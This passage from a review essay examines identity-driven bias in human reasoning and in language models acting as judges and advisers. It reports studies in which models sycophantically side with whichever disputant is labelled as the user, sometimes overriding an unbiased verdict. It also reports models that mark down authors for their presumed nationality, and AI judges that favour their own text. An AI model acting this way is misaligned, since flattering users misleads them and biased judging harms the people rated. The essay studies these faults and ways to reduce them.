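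A better check on loyalty to an employer would be to change only the name of the company that ran the test. Employees may trust their own company's tests because they know how carefully their colleagues work, so the experiment should describe the methods in full. If employees still rated identical methods higher under their employer's name, their knowledge of how their colleagues work could explain little of the difference.

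### Checking answers that one could not have produced

Someone who evaluates an AI system may know less about a subject than the system does. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how well nonexperts check a model's answers when they know it is usually right.

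In the larger of their two experiments, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions with two possible answers each. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had four steps:

1. The participant estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.
2. The participant read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and gave a new estimate.
3. The participant researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
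4. The participant gave a final estimate.

The researchers told participants that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its answers were correct 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The list of questions to research did not help overall. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers were also right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that others would do as well without AI, but the result suggests that seeing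 GPT-4's answer added little to what a person could find alone.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants became surer of the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. In one sample question, GPT-4 translated several Lojban words before choosing an answer. A person could confirm the first few translations and grow more confident in that answer, even though those words appeared in both possible answers and so didn't favor either one.

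An unbiased person can also become more confident in a wrong answer if the evidence is misleading. But over many questions, someone who reads evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in wrong answers by researching them. The participants did not, though faulty reasoning may not be the only cause, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which the easily available information is misleading. Participants moved toward the model's wrong answers less than toward its right ones, so they were not just deferring to it.

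The smaller experiment somewhat supports the idea that the first answer people see shapes their judgment. 192 people each discussed four questions with an older model, GPT-3.5. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. This group moved less toward the model's preferred answer and was more accurate when that answer was wrong. However, its overall accuracy was no better than the other group's, and the comparison for wrong answers was not planned in advance.

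Both experiments concern the prior opinion that the model is probably right. The researchers did not measure or vary anyone's group membership, and few people would have a group loyalty at stake in how a Lojban sentence is translated. Recchia and colleagues suggest that identity-like pressures could arise in practice. Someone deciding whether a company's model is safe may lean toward yes because the institution would benefit. That would be a directional goal, and for an employee who identifies with the company it could become identity-protective cognition, but neither experiment created such a situation.

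### AI judges and the author's nationality

AI judges are cheaper than people, and they can score the same text repeatedly under different labels. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) used this repeated scoring to test whether a model rates a text differently when it is told who wrote it. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health care and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how much it agreed with each of the 4,800 statements.

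Every model rated every statement ten times, with a different description of the author each time. One description named no author. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models. Most of the attributions were false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the attribution from the effect of the text.

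When the models had no information about the author, their average agreement was above 90%, whichever model had written the statements. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2% across all topics and 24.4% on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2% in Grok 2 and 2.6% in o3-mini, while Mistral's 4.5% drop was not statistically significant.

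Some individual ratings changed far more, as in these examples.

| The statement supports | Rated by | Agreement if written by "a person" | Agreement if written by a person from a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's independence | DeepSeek Reasoner | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Freedom of the press | DeepSeek Reasoner | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Ukraine's side in the war | DeepSeek Reasoner | 95% | 15% (China) |
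| Universal public health care | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (United States) |

Germani and Spitale chose these cases as illustrations, so they are not typical. But a modest average can hide a few extreme changes. If one rating in fifteen fell by 90 points and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 6 points. Using such a model to screen essays would hardly affect most authors but would severely harm a few.

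The models' explanations suggest why this happened. DeepSeek Reasoner rejected the statement on Taiwan because it expected a person from China to support the Chinese government's position. Grok 2 objected that universal public health care did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale argue that the models assume people agree with their governments, and then rate a statement from that assumed point of view. They call this bias procedural, unlike human biases, which they regard as rooted in group identity.

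This account fits the results better than general hostility toward Chinese people. The models showed no visible bias against Chinese authors on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. Loyalty to a national in-group doesn't fit the results well either, since the Chinese model marked down Chinese authors most. A more direct test would attribute statements that match the Chinese government's position to a person from China. Agreement should rise if Germani and Spitale are right, and fall if the models are hostile toward Chinese people.

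However, a written explanation may not reveal what caused a rating. Germani and Spitale also consider that later training may have taught the models to repeat official positions on sensitive subjects. In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 50% when it was told nothing about the author. When told that it had written the statement, it gave 0% and cited the Chinese government's policy. This resembles a party member who tolerates an opinion from a stranger but not from a fellow member. It is the closest thing in the study to identity-protective cognition, but only a single example.

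The bias is about identity even if it has nothing to do with protecting a group. A Chinese dissident who defends press freedom would get a lower score than someone else who wrote the same words, because the model assumes that the dissident ought to think otherwise. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Spitale recommends using language models as assistants but never as judges. The four models were already old by the end of 2026, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones. Running the same statements through current models would be enough to find out.

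### Whether models favor their own text

AI judges sometimes give higher scores to text they wrote, which is called self-preference. It has at least three possible explanations, which predict different results. The judge may be showing something like loyalty to an in-group with one member, its text may actually be better, or it may favor text in a familiar style, whoever wrote it.

| If self-preference comes from | Then the AI judge should |
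|---|---|
| Quality | Agree with independent raters or an answer key that its own text is better |
| Familiarity | Also favor text by others that resembles its own |
| Loyalty | Favor any text that carries its name, even if the label is false |

Germani and Spitale's experiment included false author labels, so it could test whether models favor text because it is labeled as their own. Overall, they did not. Three of the four models agreed less with statements when told that they had written them, whether or not they had. The fourth, o3-mini, agreed slightly more. There were exceptions on particular subjects, such as the origin of COVID-19, where Mistral's agreement was 98.3% when it was told that it was the author and about 95% when it was told that another model was.

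That seems to conflict with the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, in which models were more easily swayed by participants from their own model family, but the tasks were different. Soffer and colleagues had several participants agree on an answer and contrasted them with a second group. A model that rates one statement at a time has no rival group to compare the author with, and Tajfel and Turner thought such a comparison was necessary for group favoritism in people. Germani and Spitale also found that most of the models agreed less with statements by an unnamed language model than with statements by a person, but the differences were well under 1%.

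When statements were unlabeled, Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own than with those of other models. This is weak evidence of self-preference, because the ratings measured agreement and not quality. A model that favors a mixture of public and private health care will agree with its own statement supporting that mixture. On that topic, o3-mini agreed 95% with its own statements and 88.5% with those by Grok 2, which supported a fully public system. Models don't always agree most with their own statements, either. Grok 2 agreed less with its own statements on health care than with those of the other three models.

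Studies in which models judge quality give more support to familiarity as an explanation for bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often tell their own text from text by others. Models trained to do this better also showed a stronger preference for their own text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured how predictable each text was to the model judging it. Models gave more predictable texts higher scores than human raters did, whether or not the models had written them.

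The second result suggests that a model can favor its own writing without treating itself as a group, since its own writing is usually the most predictable to it. The first result is more consistent with something like loyalty, because recognition and preference increased together. But a model might recognize its own text by the same familiar style that it prefers, so recognition need not cause the preference. Repeating the experiment with false labels on equally predictable texts would distinguish loyalty from a preference for familiar style.

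### When companies use their own models as judges

Self-preference matters most when a company uses its own model to judge its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of political bias in which their models scored the answers. Hall objects that a model may fail to detect a bias it shares, much as a partisan person seldom feels biased. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves, and that AI judges' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

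The first objection is plausible whatever the cause of self-preference. If training has made a model treat left-leaning phrases as ordinary, it will also treat them as ordinary in another model's answers, even if loyalty plays no part. The third objection is harder to interpret because people's ratings also differ by party, so a difference between an AI judge and the average American does not by itself show which is wrong.

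An AI judge that shares a model's left slant would not necessarily overlook it. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify the slant of news articles. The models often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning, whereas a judge that regarded left-wing views as normal should have labeled left-leaning articles as neutral. The models also correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. A tendency to answer "left" could produce both errors. An AI judge with that tendency would exaggerate the left slant of its own company's model.

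## What reduces the bias in people and in models

The remedy for a biased reading depends on its cause. If Dana discounts the hours result because she misreads the numbers, printed percentages or a number line should help. If she knows the result is sound but won't say so, paying her for a correct answer may be enough. Neither should do much if accepting the result would feel like betraying her party. For that case, researchers have tried to make unwelcome evidence less threatening, strengthen people's wish to be accurate, and hide which side the evidence favors.

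### Affirming another part of the self

In 1988, the psychologist Claude Steele proposed self-affirmation theory, the idea that people defend a general sense of being good and capable. A threat to one source of that sense should hurt less when they have just been reminded of another. For example, someone who has just written about her friendships should find it easier to admit that her party was wrong about the minimum wage.

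In one experiment in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000), 72 students with strong opinions about the death penalty wrote either about a trait they valued in themselves, such as a sense of humor, or about everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. They then read a four-page report that contradicted their position. Those who had written about a valued trait responded more favorably to the report, by about 0.4 standard deviations on the average question, but their opinions of the death penalty changed no more than the other students' did.

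The researchers then tried a stronger affirmation. Another 80 students took a test of how well they read other people, and the experimenter told half of them that they had scored in the top 5%. Among the students told this, 61.9% moved at least two points toward the report on a seven-point scale, compared with 39.5% of those who got no feedback. The students answered immediately after reading the report, so the experiment didn't measure whether the change lasted. Some may also have been more receptive because the experimenter had just praised them.

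Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007) later narrowed the claim in *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, finding that affirmation helped only when something reminded people of their political identity or convictions. In negotiations over abortion policy, affirmed participants conceded more after a reminder of their convictions, but less when the emphasis was on compromise. Binning, Sherman and colleagues (2010), in *Seeing the Other Side*, applied affirmation to partisanship in the 2008 presidential election.

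Larger tests of self-affirmation have been discouraging. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, Lyons, Farhart and colleagues combined 11 experiments by eight research teams, several previously unpublished. The experiments measured conspiracy beliefs, factual beliefs, ratings of news sources and feelings about the parties. Affirmation was expected to help most when people's identity was most threatened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average extra benefit for these people was 0.00, and the margin of error excluded anything much larger than 0.01. The earlier successes had come from small samples, while one of these experiments had 3,799 participants.

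The 11 experiments did not copy the earlier ones exactly, and some may have lacked the reminder of identity that affirmation seems to need. Lyons and colleagues reply that political questions alone are enough to remind people of their party. Newer results are also mixed. *Self-affirmation and openness to change* (2025) reports that affirmation made people express more intellectual humility in face-to-face discussions. In online discussions with 722 people, affirmed participants again felt humbler, but their writing did not consistently show more humility.

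Affirmation has a better reputation in health research. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015), which covers 144 tests, says it appears to make people less defensive about health risks. The difference may arise because a smoker who reads about cancer mainly faces a threat to their self-image, which writing about a valued trait may relieve. On Kahan's account, Dana risks losing friends, and an essay about her sense of humor would not change what those friends would think. Affirmation's failures in politics are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that partisans are protecting their self-esteem than against the incentive argument.

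### Messengers from the same group

People may find an unwelcome conclusion less threatening if it comes from a member of their own group. Carpenter and Cruz (2026) tested this in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning* with a proposed 10% federal tax on meat to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, a policy few Republicans were likely to welcome.

In their first experiment, 651 Americans read the same message from an organization described as conservative, liberal or bipartisan. The researchers asked how likely participants were to try to persuade friends and family to support the tax. Sharing the source's politics made no significant difference to their answers overall.

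The second experiment measured 855 participants' own attitudes to the tax. The source was a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or the head of an agriculture company. The professor's message changed strong Democrats' attitudes more than the other messages did, and strong Republicans' attitudes less. The effect was small (standardized coefficient 0.10). The radio host had no comparable advantage among Republicans. The wording of the messages also varied to suit each speaker, so style may partly explain even the professor's effect.

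Carpenter and Cruz also measured "oneness", a feeling of shared identity with the source. Participants rated how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the source, and chose from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. In the second experiment, people who felt more oneness changed their attitudes more (r = 0.36). But they reported it after reading the message, and someone who likes an argument may feel closer to whoever made it.

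Republicans felt less oneness with the conservative host than Democrats did. A radio host who calls for a meat tax may stop seeming like a fellow conservative, even if his introduction makes him sound very conservative. This limits the whole approach, because a messenger's influence depends on the audience seeing him as one of their own, and the message itself can make them doubt that he is. The researchers measured attitudes only once after the message, so the experiments don't show how long the professor's small effect lasted.

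### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot can speak as a supporter of either party, so researchers can easily test whether the messenger matters. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025) reports an experiment that used language models to study debate among more than 3,200 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Being respectful, relying on evidence and signaling a willingness to compromise did not affect polarization, although the researchers had expected these features to make arguments work better. When a counterargument came from a supporter of the participant's own party, participants ended up less polarized in their feelings about the main parties and in their positions on ten issues. The evidence for both effects was modest, and neither was clearly statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

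In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, disagreement from a chatbot of the participant's own party also narrowed the gap in feelings about the parties. That effect did not last four weeks, and opinions on the issue barely changed. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested brought opinions closer together, though mostly on decisions that had little to do with party.

Talking with an AI therefore seems able to soften partisan feeling a little, but there is less evidence that it changes beliefs tied to a group. We might expect it to work because a chatbot can answer Dana's own objections, and she can concede a point without a friend watching. But a slanted chatbot has the same advantages. The University of Washington experiment showed that one can draw people away from their party's position, so a change of mind is not by itself evidence of less bias.

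### Asking people to be accurate

Telling people to be fair is easy, but they may believe they already are. In a pilot study, Cohen, Sherman and colleagues gave self-described patriots and critics of the United States a report suggesting that US foreign policy had helped create the conditions for the September 11 attacks. For some participants, the experimenter wore a white lab coat and said the study was about rational judgment. For others, she wore a small American flag pin and said it was about current events.

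In the lab-coat condition, patriots still judged the report more harshly than critics did, whether or not they had affirmed another value. The difference disappeared only among people who saw the flag pin and had affirmed a value. In the other groups, patriotism accounted for 25% of the variation in how people responded to the report. Every group in the study got one of the two reminders, so the lab coat may have reduced the bias, but it didn't remove it.

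People who expect to justify a view to others have a more concrete reason to be careful, but the energy-law experiment left it unclear whether this reduces the influence of party. The audience probably matters, because someone who expects to explain themselves to fellow partisans might prepare a better defense of the party's position.

Structured exercises may do more than a simple request. *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* (2021) describes an exercise in wise reasoning, which generally means considering other points of view and the limits of one's own knowledge. In the comparison groups, more conservative participants felt warmer toward their in-group and cooler toward the out-group. After the exercise, the extra warmth toward the in-group was weaker and the coolness toward the out-group was no longer detectable. This change accounted for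 only about 1% of the variation, and it was in feelings about groups, which can improve without any change in how people read evidence.

### Science curiosity

Kahan had argued that skill with numbers gives partisans better tools for defending their side. Kahan, Landrum and colleagues (2017) later developed a scale of science curiosity in *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* and reported evidence that curiosity, by contrast, counteracts political bias.

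In one experiment, participants saw two headlines about climate science and chose which story to read. One headline announced evidence that humans are changing the climate. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, highly curious people chose the story with surprising evidence against their own views.

Science curiosity is a trait that researchers can't randomly assign, so curious people may differ from others in some other way that explains the result. The finding also doesn't show that making someone more curious would make them less biased. Even a reader who chooses a story that conflicts with their views can then look for flaws in it. Editors may be able to apply the finding by emphasizing what is surprising about a result.

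### Hiding the identity

Hiding the source of a text can help keep evaluators from favoring it because of who wrote it. Many scientific journals remove authors' names before reviewers see a paper, and researchers can do the same with the names of AI models, as the Polarization Research Lab did. This may not be enough for an AI judge, which may still favor a familiar style.

Removing names would not help Dana much either, because she can tell which party a study favors from its conclusion. To hide that, someone would have to show her the methods without the results. She could then say how much a fall or a rise in reported hours should count, which would fix her likelihood ratios before she knew which one the survey found and which party it favored. Some journals use a similar procedure, called a registered report, in which reviewers accept or reject a study based on its plan.

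The drawback is that a result can be a legitimate reason to doubt a method, as when a bathroom scale shows a loss of ten kilos overnight. To allow for this, Dana could record her rating of the survey before reading its result, then explain any change. She might still rationalize, but anyone could see that her opinion fell only after she read the conclusion.

### Swapping only the label

One can test whether a source's identity affects an evaluator by changing only the label. Suppose an AI judge rates the quality of two summaries of the minimum-wage study from 0 to 10. It rates each summary 100 times under each label and gives these invented average scores.

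| Summary | No label | "From a Democratic institute" | "From a Republican institute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs held steady | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Workers lost hours | 6.2 | 6.3 | 4.9 |

The text is the same across each row, so only the label can explain the 1.4-point difference between the last two columns. The scores without a label show that most of this difference is a penalty for the Republican institute, with very little bonus for the Democratic one. The summary about jobs may be better written, so the difference between the rows is not evidence of bias.

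The judge penalizes both summaries equally, so it seems to mark down the Republican institute whatever the institute concludes. If only the summary about jobs had lost points, a better explanation would be the one Germani and Spitale gave for their results, that models give lower scores to authors who depart from their own side's views.

People would remember a text they had already rated, so a test of human evaluators has to randomly assign different people to each label. A label can also carry real information, because some institutes do better work than others. The test is therefore most convincing when the evaluator can see the full methods, or when both institutes have the same track record.

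### Telling a model to ignore identity

Lei and colleagues found that agents favor peers with similar personas. They tested three prompts for reducing this favoritism, using GPT-4o and advanced exam questions.

- The identity-blind instruction told the agent to keep its persona but to judge each answer only on whether it was correct. It warned the agent not to let a shared background influence its view of a peer's accuracy.
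- Structured counterfactual reasoning had three steps. The agent gave a reason why each peer might be wrong, then a reason why each might be right, and then decided.
- The heterogeneous perspective ensemble asked the agent to imagine the views of a neutral "Logician" and a doubting "Skeptic", and to combine them with its own view and those of its peers.

All three prompts substantially reduced favoritism. The simplest, the identity-blind instruction, worked best, and the imagined advisers helped least. If the agents had been defending a group in the way Kunda described, a short instruction probably would not have worked so well. The result fits better with a shortcut that the agents drop when told to.

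The score that Lei and colleagues used can also improve if an agent ignores both peers, because it then shows no favoritism. Such an agent would also miss correct answers from its peers. A fuller test would check whether the instruction makes agents more willing to accept a correct answer from a dissimilar peer, since failing to accept such answers was the agents' most serious failure in the original experiment.

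The instruction also names the exact bias the experiment measures, but developers can't always anticipate which detail about a person will influence a model. Giving the model a neutral persona is no substitute, since *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* found that a persona barely changed how much the user's identity shifted a model's answers.

### Whether the instruction removes the bias

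A model told to ignore a label it has already read can only guess how it would have answered without it. Researchers can check that guess by giving the same model the same case without the label, which they can't do with a person who already knows the label.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, made this comparison with GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They adapted 65 yes-or-no cases from an existing dataset, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They measured each answer in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes", so an increase of one logit multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The table shows how far, on average, each model's answers were from those it gave when the case did not mention race or gender.

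| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, but the instructions also partly reduced the average differences between racial and gender groups. This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A developer who looked only at group averages would therefore have concluded that the instructions were helping. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favored men without an instruction. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favored women by a wider margin. Some of the added distance from the blind answers may come from the extra wording, since any new sentence in a prompt can change how firmly a model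 answers.

Sycophancy showed a similar pattern. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash the dishes right after dinner or leave them to soak. Each prompt contained both people's full accounts, and only the label showing which account was the user's changed. Moving the label to a party raised GPT-4.1's support for that party by an average of 9.34 logits, enough to turn a 1% chance of siding with them into a 99% chance. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favor the party not labeled as the user, by 5.94 logits. Qwen2.5-7B strongly favored the user whatever the instruction.

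These results suggest that an instruction can make a model compensate for a bias without restoring the judgment it would have made without the biasing information. The same may be true of the identity-blind instruction, because that experiment also measured favoritism as an average. Lei and colleagues had a version of their task in which the peers' personas were hidden. Comparing each instructed answer with the answer to the same question in that version would show whether the instruction removed the bias or only offset it on average.

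### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor also showed the models the verdict of a fresh copy that had not seen the biasing information. In the disputes, the copy read about "Person D" and "Person Q" with no sign of which one was the user. The models mostly accepted the copy's verdict, and their answers came closer to the blind answers than they did with any instruction. In the cases about loans and promotions, no significant bias for or against any group remained.

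Some sycophancy remained in the disputes. GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favored the user and 76% of the time when it did not. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, because the model sometimes overrode an unbiased verdict it had been shown. The difference shows that the user's label still influenced the final answer, but this could be due to the same automatic bias that shaped the original answers. A developer could avoid the problem by making the copy's verdict final.

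The method depends on knowing what to hide. When the models had to write the blinded prompt themselves, they often left clues. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but when told to ignore them, it kept gendered pronouns in a third of its prompts. In the disputes, the models rarely consulted a copy unprompted, and when they did, they often left out information it needed. Political identity would be harder still to remove, because a user's job, town or choice of words can hint at their party. Deleting all of these would also remove facts a good answer might need, such as Carl's job as a restaurant manager.

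### Opposed evaluators

When the identity can't be hidden, one can choose evaluators with opposing biases. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and settle in advance what each possible result would mean. Stagnaro and colleagues took a step in this direction by having one of the researchers behind the original gun-control experiment approve their sample beforehand, which made it harder to blame the sample when they failed to find motivated numeracy. Ditto and his critics could similarly agree on a list of political issues before measuring whether liberals or conservatives are more biased.

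Like Dana's advance rating of the survey, adversarial collaboration makes it harder to discover a flaw only after seeing the result. It doesn't make either side less biased, and it can't correct an assumption that both sides share. Its benefit is hard to measure because nobody can settle the same dispute both with and without it.

Rating systems can apply the same idea to large numbers of people. Suppose 300 left-wing and 100 right-wing users rate two notes that correct a misleading post. The first note seems helpful to 90% of the left-wing users and 10% of the right-wing users, and the second to 60% of each group. By a simple count, the first note wins, 70% to 60%. If a note needs a majority in both groups, only the second passes. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a more elaborate version of this rule. It estimates users' viewpoints from their past ratings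 and favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

Such a rule stops the larger camp from outvoting the smaller one, but both camps can share a mistake, and either can block a true note that it dislikes. Developers could apply the rule to the ratings they use in training, rewarding a chatbot only for answers that both Democrats and Republicans consider fair. The chatbot might learn to present evidence evenly, or to discuss the minimum wage so vaguely that neither Dana nor Carl objects.
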